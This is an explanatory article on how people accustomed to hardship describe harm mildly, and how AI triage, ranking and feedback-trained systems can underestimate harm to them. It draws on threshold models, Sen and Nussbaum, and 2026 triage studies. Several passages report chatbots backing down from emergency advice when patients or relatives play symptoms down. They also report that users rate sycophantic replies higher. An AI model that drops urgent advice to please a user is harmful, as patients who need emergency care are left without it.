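# Correcting expectation-driven underreporting when AI systems infer harm from expressed distress

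## What is expectation-driven underreporting of harm?

Expectation-driven underreporting occurs when people describe a harm as milder than others would because they have come to expect little better. For example, two tenants live in equally damp flats, and both have mould behind their beds and cough through the winter. One moved in last year from a dry house and tells the housing officer that the place is unbearable. The other has lived in damp rooms since childhood, like most people she knows, and says her flat is fine. An officer who relies on these answers will send the builders to the first tenant.

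Several kinds of AI system use *expressed distress*, meaning what people say or show about their suffering through complaints, ratings, tone or feedback, as evidence of how much harm there is. Health triage tools rank patients partly by the symptoms they describe. Assistants judge how urgent a message is from its wording. Developers train chatbots and recommender systems on users' ratings and choices, and researchers use software to estimate the well-being of whole populations from what people write or answer. In all of these, a mild description tends to lower the estimate of harm. If the people who describe harm mildly are also the people who have suffered the most of it, the systems will underestimate the harm to them, and this error will hurt them.

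### From the condition to the words

The tenant's answer is the last step in a chain that starts with the condition, which includes the water in the walls, the spores in the air and whatever they do to her lungs. The condition causes felt harm, which is how bad she finds it to live there. She judges that felt harm against some standard of what counts as bad, then picks a word or a number. A lifetime of damp rooms can alter more than one of these steps, and the answer "fine" doesn't show which ones changed.

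She may be as miserable as the newcomer and yet reserve the word "bad" for homes where the ceiling has come down. This is *scale shift*, in which the same felt harm gets a different word or number. It happens because people differ in their *reporting thresholds*, the levels of harm at which they move from one answer, such as "moderate", to the next, such as "severe". *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example from the US National Research Council. Someone with chronic pain rated it at 7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. After going through the worse pain of a kidney stone, they rated the chronic pain at 5, although it had not changed.

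Or she may really mind the damp less than the newcomer does. She sleeps in the drier room, has arranged her days around the cold, and no longer notices the smell. That is *changed evaluation*, a real change in how much a person minds a condition, and her mild answer is then an accurate account of her feelings. Whether it needs correcting depends on the use someone makes of it. A researcher who wants to know how unhappy she is has no error to fix, while a program that uses her answer to find the wettest walls does. (Whether contentment of this kind deserves respect is a further, moral question.)

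She may also not know that anything is wrong with her. If everyone in the building coughs, nobody may think of a cough as a symptom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* mentions people who are very sick but say, and believe, that their health is fine. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unsanitary. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food, and began to protest to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. This is one philosopher's account of a visit, and it relies on recollection for what the women thought before the programme. But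 if it is right, complaints rose while at least some conditions were improving, and a system that treats fewer complaints as less harm could mistake that improvement for a decline.

Some people stay silent about harm because of fear, stigma or lack of access. This differs from expectation-driven underreporting because they know how bad their situation is, and raising their expectations would not make them speak.

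Scale shift and changed evaluation are conceptually distinct but hard to tell apart in data. Health researchers face this difficulty when they study *response shift*, changes in patients' ratings that changes in their condition do not fully explain. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* notes that patients with an illness or disability generally rate their quality of life higher than other people imagine they would. Either true adaptation or mere recalibration of the rating scale would produce this gap. The paper also discusses an earlier study in which people recovering from surgery reported no improvement. They may not have improved, or their standard may have risen as they improved.

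*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* attributes the problem to the lack of an external standard. A technician can calibrate a device against a standard of known accuracy, but a person rating her own life has only her own standard. Expectations seem to affect that standard. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, links changes in it, called recalibration, to what patients had expected of their health and to comparisons with their own past or with people in poorer health. Because those studies concern patients whose health had changed, they apply only by analogy to someone born into hardship, who has no better past for comparison.

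### The threshold model

Statisticians describe the last steps of the chain with a threshold model. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the model with age. A survey might ask respondents whether they are a child, a young adult, middle-aged or elderly, without asking for their date of birth. "Elderly" might begin at 40 in a country with low life expectancy, but much later in the United States. Someone comparing only the answers could easily misjudge which country has the older population.

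For harm, let $h_i$ be the felt harm of person $i$, on a continuous scale where higher is worse. The person chooses among $K$ answers in order of severity. Hanandita and Tampubolon (2015), in *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health*, who applied the model to older people in Indonesia, used five: none, mild, moderate, severe and extreme. Each person has thresholds $\tau_i^1 < \tau_i^2 < \dots < \tau_i^{K-1}$ of their own, and gives answer $k$ when

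$$\tau_i^{k-1} < h_i < \tau_i^{k}.$$

In words, a person gives answer $k$ when their felt harm lies between their thresholds $k-1$ and $k$. (Setting $\tau_i^0 = -\infty$ and $\tau_i^K = \infty$ leaves the lowest and highest answers open-ended.) Some invented figures for the tenants, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Felt harm | "Mild" starts at | "Moderate" starts at | "Severe" starts at | "Extreme" starts at | Answer |
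|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | severe |
| Long-term tenant, scale shift | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | mild |
| Long-term tenant, changed evaluation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | mild |

Someone who hears only "mild" cannot tell whether the long-term tenant suffers as much as the newcomer or far less. Collecting answers from thousands of tenants does not by itself help. King and colleagues let both felt harm and thresholds depend on a person's measured traits, such as age or income. In its simplest form the model has

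$$h_i = X_i\beta + \text{random error}, \qquad \tau_i^1 = V_i\gamma^1, \qquad \tau_i^k = \tau_i^{k-1} + e^{V_i\gamma^k},$$

where $X_i$ and $V_i$ are lists of traits, and $\beta$ and the $\gamma$s are the weights to estimate. The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order. Poverty plausibly belongs in both lists, since it may make life worse and also raise the level at which people call it bad. When the two lists coincide, King and colleagues warn, the answers alone barely identify the separate effects, and such separation as the estimate achieves comes from the curved shape of the threshold formula. So if poor and rich respondents say "mild" equally often, they may be suffering equally, or the poor may be suffering a good deal more and using higher thresholds.

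Researchers have many names for differences in thresholds, including "reporting heterogeneity", "differential item functioning" and "response category cut-point shift", and they are not always careful about what these names cover. For example, Hanandita and Tampubolon write that poor people may report better health than richer people with an equally severe problem because they have a much higher tolerance for health problems. "Tolerance" could describe either of the long-term tenant's rows in the table.

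King and colleagues also assume in their model that people perceive their own level correctly on average, with only random error. A tenant who does not know she is ill violates that assumption, and no adjustment of her thresholds will reveal the illness.

Going further requires information beyond the person's answer. An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an imaginary person, whom people rate on the same scale as themselves. Because everyone rates the same imaginary person, differences in the ratings can reveal differences in thresholds. Any question whose true answer is the same for everyone can be used this way and is called a *calibration question*. An *objective deprivation indicator*, such as a blood pressure reading or a lack of clean water, does not depend on the person's own rating, so it can pick up harm she is unaware of. A *counterfactual report* is what she would say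 about her present condition if she had better options, information or experience. Unlike the others, it can't be collected from her today, so researchers have to estimate it.

### Adaptive preferences

The idea that hardship can change what people want, and not only how they talk, comes from philosophy and economics. A person has an *adaptive preference* when they stop wanting something because they cannot have it. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticize the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy individual wants. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster observes that, for the utilitarian, excluding the fox from the grapes causes no loss of welfare, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is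 a poor justification for keeping them from him.

The economist Amartya Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, argues against a related idea, that utility measures how well people live, whether utility means pleasure, satisfied desire or choice. He describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made content, and argues that this pleasure does not give the person a high standard of living. Desire is also a poor measure, because people without hope lose the courage to want things and end up "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". He thinks we can compare the strength of desires across rich and poor, but the result is distorted. Choices do not offer a direct comparison, because each person makes only their own, and people often choose for the sake of something other than their own good.

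Sen counts happiness as one of the things that make a life go well, and he gives desires some value as evidence of what people care about, though he considers that evidence systematically biased. On this reading, his argument favours correcting self-reports over ignoring them. He later applied the argument to figures on reported illness.

Nussbaum, a philosopher who builds on Sen's work, argues against what she calls subjective welfarism, the position that all existing preferences are on a par and that social choice should aggregate them. Her cases show that people can adapt to harm to different degrees. Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage, seems always to have thought the abuse painful and bad, but accepted it as part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less for heavier work, and did not think this bad at all. Asking Vasanti about pain might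 have revealed the harm to her, but it is hard to think of a question about job satisfaction that would have done the same for Jayamma.

Nussbaum also thinks that Elster condemns too much. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. She considers such adjustments mostly healthy. She also finds Elster's account too narrow, because it requires that the fox once wanted the grapes, while many of the women Sen writes about have gone without all their lives. Nussbaum argues that we need an account of what people have a right to in order to say which adaptations are regrettable. But she doesn't think people's wants are irrelevant to what is good for them, and she gives some weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back.

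All of this concerns what people want, which can differ from how they describe their situation. One tenant may call her flat terrible but not want to leave, while another badly wants to leave but says the flat is "fine". An AI system that learns from both choices and descriptions can pick up problems from either.

### The objection to aligning AI with preferences

The argument entered AI research through work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. One proposal is that a system should follow a person's *revealed preferences*, the preferences their behaviour shows. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, objects that people prefer some things that harm them, that they have preferences (some of them malicious) about how others live, and that preferences adapt to circumstances. On the last point he quotes Sen, who argues that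 people who have known little but misfortune may want less because they mistakenly believe it is all they are entitled to hope for. An AI system that responded to their preferences, even in combination with their stated intentions, could then act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

Gabriel offers this as a philosophical argument, without measurements from any AI system. It does bear on how developers train such systems. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The method assumes that a reward function, plus some noise, describes those judgements well. In the most common formula the probability that a person picks option $c$ is

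$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the value she expects from the option and $\lambda$ measures how reliably she picks the better one. A low $\lambda$ makes her choices more random. It does not make them lean in any particular direction, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's departures from the ideal are systematic. Suppose a user gives top marks to curt, half-right medical advice because she has never had better. She will probably do so every time. Under the formula her consistency counts as satisfaction, and further ratings from her make the estimate more confident without making it more accurate.

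The general difficulty is that behaviour $B$ depends on context $C$ as well as on the mental state $M$ behind it. The course slides of Stanford's *Whose Preferences?* write this as $P(B \mid M, C) \neq P(B \mid M)$ and give the example of a postdoc who writes shorter reviews than a senior professor because she writes them at midnight after a 60-hour week. A person's learned expectations are also part of the context, and they are harder to observe than working hours.

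Gabriel then considers alternatives that resemble some of the corrections above. A system might follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, or it might serve their interests, including goods such as health, nutrition and shelter that others can assess more objectively. He points out that following informed preferences would mean applying a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, so the method would no longer rest strictly on observation.

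## How can an AI system that reads distress neglect the worst-off?

Asha and Ben have both applied to a pain clinic with one free place, and an AI system gives the place to whoever reports more harm. On a scale from 0 to 10, Asha's felt harm is 7 and Ben's is 5, so she is worse off. But Asha has been in pain since her teens and comes from a family where everybody worked through it, and it takes a lot for her to call something severe. Ben was healthy until last spring.

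| | Felt harm | "Mild" starts at | "Moderate" starts at | "Severe" starts at | "Extreme" starts at | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | moderate |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 | severe |

The system receives only the two answers, and it picks Ben. That would have been right if both applicants had used the words in the same way. But Asha is on the boundary between "severe" and "extreme" by Ben's thresholds, and Ben is on the boundary between "mild" and "moderate" by Asha's. If the system applied either set of thresholds to both applicants, Ben would not outrank Asha.

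The thresholds also determine how much worse Asha's pain would have to be for her to get the place. With Ben at 5, she loses at any level up to 7.5. Between 7.5 and 9 they both answer "severe" and tie, and she wins outright only above 9. If she stays at 7 and Ben's harm varies, he wins once his passes 4.5. So when his harm is between 4.5 and 7, the place goes to the person who suffers less, whereas a coin toss would give Asha an even chance.

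More answer options would not help her much, since on a slider from 0 to 100 she might still put herself at 45 and Ben might put himself at 65. A larger sample would not help much either if the people around her share her standards. If the clinic opened a branch in the district with the worst average report, it could easily choose Ben's district.

All this assumes scale shift. If Asha's pain had instead come to bother her less than Ben's bothers him, the system could receive the same two answers, and a clinic that wants to relieve the most suffering would be right to choose Ben.

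### How training preserves the error

A system that learns from reports can extend the error to people who have not applied yet. Let $r$ be a person's report, $h$ their felt harm and $s$ the amount by which they understate it, so that $r = h - s$. A developer trains a model to predict $r$ from traits $x$ that the system can observe, such as district or medical history, by making the squared error as small as possible. With enough data, and a flexible enough model, the prediction approaches the average report among people with those traits:

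$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid x].$$

The last term does not shrink as the data grow. If people with Asha's history understate their harm by 2 points on average, the model will estimate their harm 2 points too low, however many of them it learns from. Checking the model against new reports will not reveal the error, because those reports understate harm by the same 2 points. A model that predicted felt harm perfectly would do worse on that check than one that reproduced the understatement.

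Feedback can have a similar effect, as with the user who gives poor medical advice top marks because she has never had better. Developers who optimise for ratings have a reason to keep giving people like her the same advice. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about medical chatbots. A user who has just played down a symptom will find a reassuring reply helpful, so satisfaction scores reward that reply even when it is clinically unsafe. The paper cites earlier research in which people rated sycophantic answers, which agree with whatever the user thinks, as better and more trustworthy.

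Developers may also train a system on past decisions. The clinic's records show that Ben improved with treatment, but because Asha was refused it, they don't show how she would have done. A model trained to imitate these decisions will treat people who say "moderate" as able to wait. The refusal may also affect Asha's later answers. If she comes to expect even less as a result, and her threshold for "moderate" rises from 5 to 7.5, she will answer "mild" next year even if her felt harm is still 7. The system could then infer that she is recovering.

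The error persists until somebody brings in information from outside the loop, such as an examination of her spine. This argument is based on how such systems learn, and none of the experiments below follows a system through successive rounds of training on its own users' reports. They mostly test whether milder words get a less urgent response, which is one link in the loop.

### When friends or relatives play symptoms down

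OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it between 9 and 11 January. According to their study log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 30 clinical cases in two versions, one with measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results and one without. They sent each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance or transport, and whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms.

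ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already classified each scenario. For the half that the study calls edge cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

In the edge cases, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without the minimising statement and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a summary for clinicians, reports that the shift was towards less urgent care. Shifts were four times as common with the statement, but the study reports the effect as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, and the pooled odds rose from 8:232 to 32:208, a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is larger because it comes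 from a model that gives each case its own baseline and estimates the effect within a case. The advice shifts much more easily in some cases than in others, and pooling them makes the odds ratio smaller.

It is less clear how much harm these shifts would do. The minimising statement seldom pushed advice below the range of urgency the physicians considered acceptable, since only about 3 of the 480 edge-case responses fell below it. In cases where the single correct answer was to see a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the statement did not increase under-triage (advice less urgent than the case requires). The rate was 17.9% without the statement and 13.4% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

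The study is better known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure pools all 16 conditions, so it does not measure the effect of minimising. It comes from 33 of 64 responses to two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and the asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33. In four classic emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, notes that the study assessed the system at a single point in time and that updates may change its performance.

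This experiment tests minimising language, not low expectations. Its messages list all the patient's symptoms and then add someone else's opinion that they are minor, which a good system could learn to discount. When Asha answers "moderate", the system may have no fuller account to compare it with. The people most used to pain may also leave symptoms out, and none of the 16 conditions simulates that.

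### Did the answer format cause the errors?

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) objected to the test's format. The chatbot had to reply with a letter from A to D, using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. People do not use health chatbots like this. The first version of the reply, from March 2026, attributed the triage failures to the format rather than the models' ability.

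One experiment strongly supported that conclusion. The researchers used their own asthma case to test five models, running each model 25 times with answers limited to a letter and 25 times with free-text answers. When limited to a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in free text. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

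The researchers later repeated the test with the original study's 60 scenarios and six models, and got the opposite result. On the four emergency scenarios (the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements), the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's voice, the rate was 50% if the models answered freely and 21% if they had to choose a letter. The 50% rate makes the free-text answers look worse than most of them were. They typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if some further sign appeared, which the automated judges scored as "within 24–48 hours". Forced letters therefore caused much of the apparent under-triage for some models on one asthma case, but they do not explain it in general. Fraile Navarro and colleagues narrowed their title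 and conclusions accordingly.

The reply also reports an effect of minimising that stands despite the dispute over format. The researchers ran the original asthma and ketoacidosis messages, in the versions without measurements, through all 16 conditions on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 13 of 16 responses without the minimising statement and in only 3 of 16 with it. This drop is far bigger than in the original study, and it occurred in emergencies, where delay is most dangerous. However, it rests on two cases and one model, and the researchers again used the forced-letter format. On this evidence, a friend's reassuring remark can make one model recommend emergency care much less often without affecting another model's recommendations.

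### When patients minimise their own symptoms

In October 2026 Mittal and colleagues reported tests in which patients themselves played down their problems. They studied three health services on WhatsApp: a diabetes coach in Kenya, a hearing service in South Africa and a respiratory screening programme in India. Each service ran on both a general model (ChatGPT or Claude) and MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine. An AI model played the patients, whom local experts based on real users and their constraints.

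The chatbots often recognised an emergency but then weakened their advice when the patient played down the symptoms. In Kenya, a simulated patient 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the chatbot told her to get urgent care. She then said she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replied that this could be normal, although she had given it no new clinical reason to change its advice. At first, the Kenyan service kept to its emergency advice in only 2 of the 9 scenarios in which patients minimised their symptoms.

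After several rounds of changes, the Kenyan chatbots maintained their advice in all of these scenarios. This took more than better instructions, because some of the failures came from the software around the model. One component ended the conversation whenever the patient wrote something like "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved. The repairs to the South African chatbot were less complete. The revised version did not agree that a child with possible meningitis could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

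These figures warrant caution. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the patients and judged the conversations. The researchers also added scenarios between rounds, and until the last round in Kenya, the chatbot carried its memory of one simulated patient over to the next. Mittal and Mundhra work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing framework.

These simulated patients also differ from Asha. They played symptoms down because they were frightened, could not afford care or could not lose a day's work, and many seemed to want permission to stay at home. Asha also differs from the scripted patients in Joy and Farhan's *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark in which patients press a model to drop its urgent advice, for instance by insisting that nobody they know would rush to hospital over this. Developers can train a chatbot to resist such pressure, but that would not help Asha if she has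 never thought of her symptom as worth mentioning, because the chatbot would give no warning for her to argue against.

Models don't reliably ask her more questions, although that seems the obvious remedy. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that unfold over several messages. When the models were given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, and the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of their responses stuck to asking. Her answers may not help much either, since *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that evidence beyond the first complaint did not improve models' triage.

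Models often give conditional advice instead of asking. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% advised the patient to seek more urgent care if something further turned out to be true. This works well when the condition is a glucose reading, but less well when the patient has to judge severity. Hua and colleagues reproduce a May 2026 ChatGPT answer that advises a dizzy user to call emergency services if the dizziness is "new/severe". Dizziness isn't new to someone who has had it for years, and she may not call it severe until she can't stand. The advice therefore depends again on her reporting threshold, which she now has to apply to herself.

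Chatbots triage more accurately from prepared messages than from what members of the public tell them. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots given clinically complete messages under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies. Those that missed fewer emergencies also sent more people to urgent care unnecessarily. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, describes a randomised study in which a model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public supplied the information, partly because they left things out. That study used assigned scenarios, so it cannot show whether people accustomed to hardship leave out more.

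### Does stronger language get more help?

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, found that stronger expression can lead to less help. So if mild language also gets people less help, complaining more forcefully may not reliably solve the problem. Nor may a system reliably correct for tone by adding a fixed amount to its estimate of harm for every restrained message.

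Researchers took patient messages about cancer treatment and health questions from Reddit, and changed the style while trying to keep the clinical facts the same. They made nine kinds of change, including typos, extra spaces, hedging words such as "maybe", and what they called colourful language, with exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really" and "very". Four models then advised on each message. The researchers compared the changes in advice with how much a model's advice varied when it answered the same unaltered message again.

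Colourful language had the largest effect, so a patient who wrote more dramatically could end up with less care. Switches from advising care to recommending that patients manage at home were 6.5 percentage points above that baseline, compared with 3.0 points for hedging and an average of 4.6 across all nine changes. Many of the switches were mistakes by the clinicians' standards, and colourful language increased wrong advice to manage at home by 5.9 points.

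These numbers make the direction of the effect look more certain than it is. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported that altered messages led to 7 to 9% more suggestions of self-care, but in the paper that range describes changes of advice in either direction. Overall accuracy did not change. Gourabathina and colleagues say their results show brittleness, and that they do not claim any particular change will reliably raise or lower the level of care. Colourful language is also a poor stand-in for severe distress. Adding "wow" to a message makes it livelier but does not describe worse pain, and a reader might reasonably take the message less seriously.

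A follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four models with 36 medical students who read versions of similar messages and answered the same questions. The models changed their recommendations more than the students did when the writing style or the patient's gender changed. The models were also far more cautious overall, and the students suggested self-care about 37% more often. A model can therefore recommend more care on average and still vary its recommendations according to how people write.

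Both studies used GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. These models are old, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to newer ones. Most of the named models in the other triage tests date from the first half of 2026 or before, so those results may not hold for the newest systems either. However, tests by Mittal and colleagues from October 2026 suggest that models newer than those of 2024 are still sensitive to a patient's wording.

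None of these triage tests makes patients compete for a single place, as Asha and Ben do. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, comes closer. He gave 14 models sets of requests for help with rent, medical bills or education and asked them to rank the requests or divide $10,000 among the claimants. The stated cause of the need had roughly ten times as large an effect as race or gender. For example, someone laid off after weak sales tended to do better than someone who had lost a job through drinking. So claimants with otherwise similar needs can receive different amounts depending on the reason they give. But Lukk varied how much the claimants were to blame, not how strongly they complained. A direct test would keep the facts of two cases the same and change only the words for how bad things are, so that one applicant says "moderate" where the other says "severe".

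## Do deprived people report less harm than they suffer?

Deprived people often fail to report illnesses that a test would detect, mainly because no doctor has ever diagnosed them. There is much less evidence that they use milder terms than other people would for the suffering they do feel, and some suggests the opposite. Most of the evidence comes from India, because Sen used Indian figures and later researchers have tried to check his argument against Indian surveys.

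### Illness in Kerala and Bihar

*Health* (2002), a short medical journal article by Sen, compares reported illness across Indian states. People in Kerala could expect to live to about 74, longer than in any other state, and nearly all young people there could read. Yet Keralans reported far more illness than people in any other state, even within the same age group. People in Bihar, where lives were short and schools and clinics were poor, reported some of the lowest rates. Americans reported the same diseases at higher rates than Keralans did. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would seem healthier than Kerala, and Kerala healthier than the United States.

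Other surveys show the same pattern. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, went back to surveys from the 1950s and found that Kerala's reported illness stayed well above the national average and Bihar's well below it. The gap between Kerala and the rest of the country has also grown. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, Keralans reported illness at twice the national rate in 1995 (112 cases per 1,000 people against 56) and nearly four times that rate in 2018 (294 against 79).

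Sen's explanation is that people who grow up among untreated disease may take a treatable symptom for a normal part of life, while schooling and clinics teach people to recognise it. In an earlier lecture, *Objectivity and Position* (1992), he says that regular visits to a doctor make people both healthier and more aware of what is wrong with them. Reported illness can therefore rise while real illness falls.

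Sen's lecture also describes a study of Bengal in 1944, after the famine, in which hardly any widows said they were in "indifferent health", while many widowers did. The lecture gives no percentages and no examination of the widows to compare with their answers, so the contrast does not show that they were as ill as the widowers. Their answers may have been accurate, though this seems unlikely after a famine.

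Sen has somewhat better grounds for thinking that Indian women in general underreported illness. After the first months of life and until about age 35 or 40, girls and women tended to die at higher rates than boys and men of the same age. Yet women typically reported no more illness than men, and sometimes much less. Sen attributes this partly to women's lack of schooling and partly to their acceptance of discomfort as part of life. But some of the extra deaths, such as those in childbirth, may not have followed a long illness that a survey could have detected.

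### Were Keralans really sicker?

A group can live longer and report more illness even if everyone answers accurately. Someone with diabetes who reaches 80 with the help of a clinic has decades of illness to report. Without the clinic he might die at 55, and later surveys would not include him. Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) discuss a related possibility in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* When chronic diseases first spread in a developing country, they tend to affect richer people more because of how those people live. The rich may then report more illness because they have more of it.

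The wording of the surveys gives some support to this view. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the early surveys counted people as ill if, for example, they had spent at least a day in bed or could not go about their normal activities. Later surveys counted any departure from physical or mental well-being. Kerala ranked high under both definitions, which would be surprising if Keralans merely called themselves ill more readily. This evidence isn't decisive, because a labourer who would lose a day's wages by staying in bed may go to work with the same fever that keeps a clerk at home.

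Blood pressure readings are a better check on what people report. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) used data on 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 from a 2010 survey of four Indian states. Interviewers asked whether a health professional had ever told them that they had high blood pressure, and survey staff then took three readings. Blood pressure counted as high if the average was above 140 for the upper figure or above 90 for the lower one.

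| State | Reported a diagnosis | Had high readings | Reported no diagnosis, among those with high readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Punjab | 20% | 54% | 75% |
| Karnataka | 16% | 41% | 74% |
| Rajasthan | 3% | 47% | 94% |
| All four | 17% | 43% | 77% |

Reported high blood pressure was eleven times as common in Kerala as in Rajasthan, but readings showed that the condition was less common in Kerala. This strongly supports Sen's claim that reports can put states in the wrong order, although it covers only one disease and doesn't include Bihar or the United States.

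Treatment complicates the comparison, however. Of the Keralans with normal readings, 28% said they had a diagnosis. Onur and Velamuri count these answers as errors, but some of these people were probably taking tablets that worked. If all of them were, about 52% of the Keralans had the condition, slightly more than the roughly 48% of people in Rajasthan. Either way, the reports greatly exaggerate the difference between the two states.

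### Missing diagnoses

These figures show missing diagnoses, but they are poor evidence of low expectations. The survey asked whether a health professional had diagnosed the condition, so a woman who has never had her blood pressure taken truthfully answers no. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so she may have no suffering to understate, and she might give the same answer even if she expected excellent care.

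A comparison with England supports this interpretation. Onur and Velamuri found that self-reported high blood pressure was 26 percentage points less common than measured high blood pressure in their Indian sample, and they cite a similar gap in an English study. That gap would be surprising in England if low expectations were the main cause. Consistent with this, household spending did not predict who went undiagnosed in India. However, people there who could read were about 7 percentage points less likely to be undiagnosed, and people with indoor plumbing were about 5 points less likely. An AI system that treats "no known conditions" as good health will still overlook undiagnosed people, but they need a blood pressure check more than a correction to their self-reports.

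The size of the gap also depends on the test. In Onur and Velamuri's study, only 4% of people reported chronic lung disease, while 43% of those with valid results failed a breathing test. Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Non-Communicable Diseases Prevalence in India*, found almost no gap, with 5.9% of adults reporting a diagnosis of asthma or lung disease and 5.2% failing the test. Age explains part of the difference, since their survey included adults from 18 upwards. They also used a stricter test. Both studies counted it as a sign of disease if a person blew out less than 70% of a full breath in the first second, but Vellakkal and colleagues also required the volume blown out in that second to be less than 80% of the predicted amount in all three attempts. Onur and Velamuri advise caution about their own lung results because they had valid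 tests for only 577 people.

Vellakkal and colleagues studied whether chronic disease in India mainly affects the rich or the poor. They used a 2007 survey of 12,198 people in six states to compare reported diagnoses with what they called standardised measures. Some of these were physical tests, and others were questions about symptoms.

| Condition and standardised measure | Reported diagnosis, poorest fifth | Reported diagnosis, richest fifth | Standardised measure, poorest fifth | Standardised measure, richest fifth |
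|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (readings) | 5.3% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 21.3% |
| Asthma and lung disease (breathing test) | 7.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Poor vision (eye chart) | 5.1% | 6.6% | 19.5% | 12.4% |
| Angina (symptom questions) | 3.0% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 3.4% |
| Depression (symptom questions) | 2.4% | 2.9% | 10.1% | 5.6% |

They summarise each pattern with a *concentration index*,

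$$C = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(h, R)}{\mu},$$

where $h$ records whether a person is ill, $R$ is the person's rank by wealth and $\mu$ is the share of people who are ill. The index is positive when illness is concentrated among the rich and negative when it is concentrated among the poor. After adjustment for age, it fell from 0.19 to 0.03 for high blood pressure when readings replaced diagnoses. For depression it went from 0.07 to −0.13, so a disease of the rich became a disease of the poor.

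The blood pressure figures are the easiest to interpret. Rich people were nearly three times as likely to have a diagnosis, but only slightly more likely to have high readings. The vision figures measure different things, because the diagnosis was of cataract, while the chart detects poor sight from any cause. People who owned glasses wore them for the test, so a short-sighted person who could not afford a pair might fail it without having a cataract.

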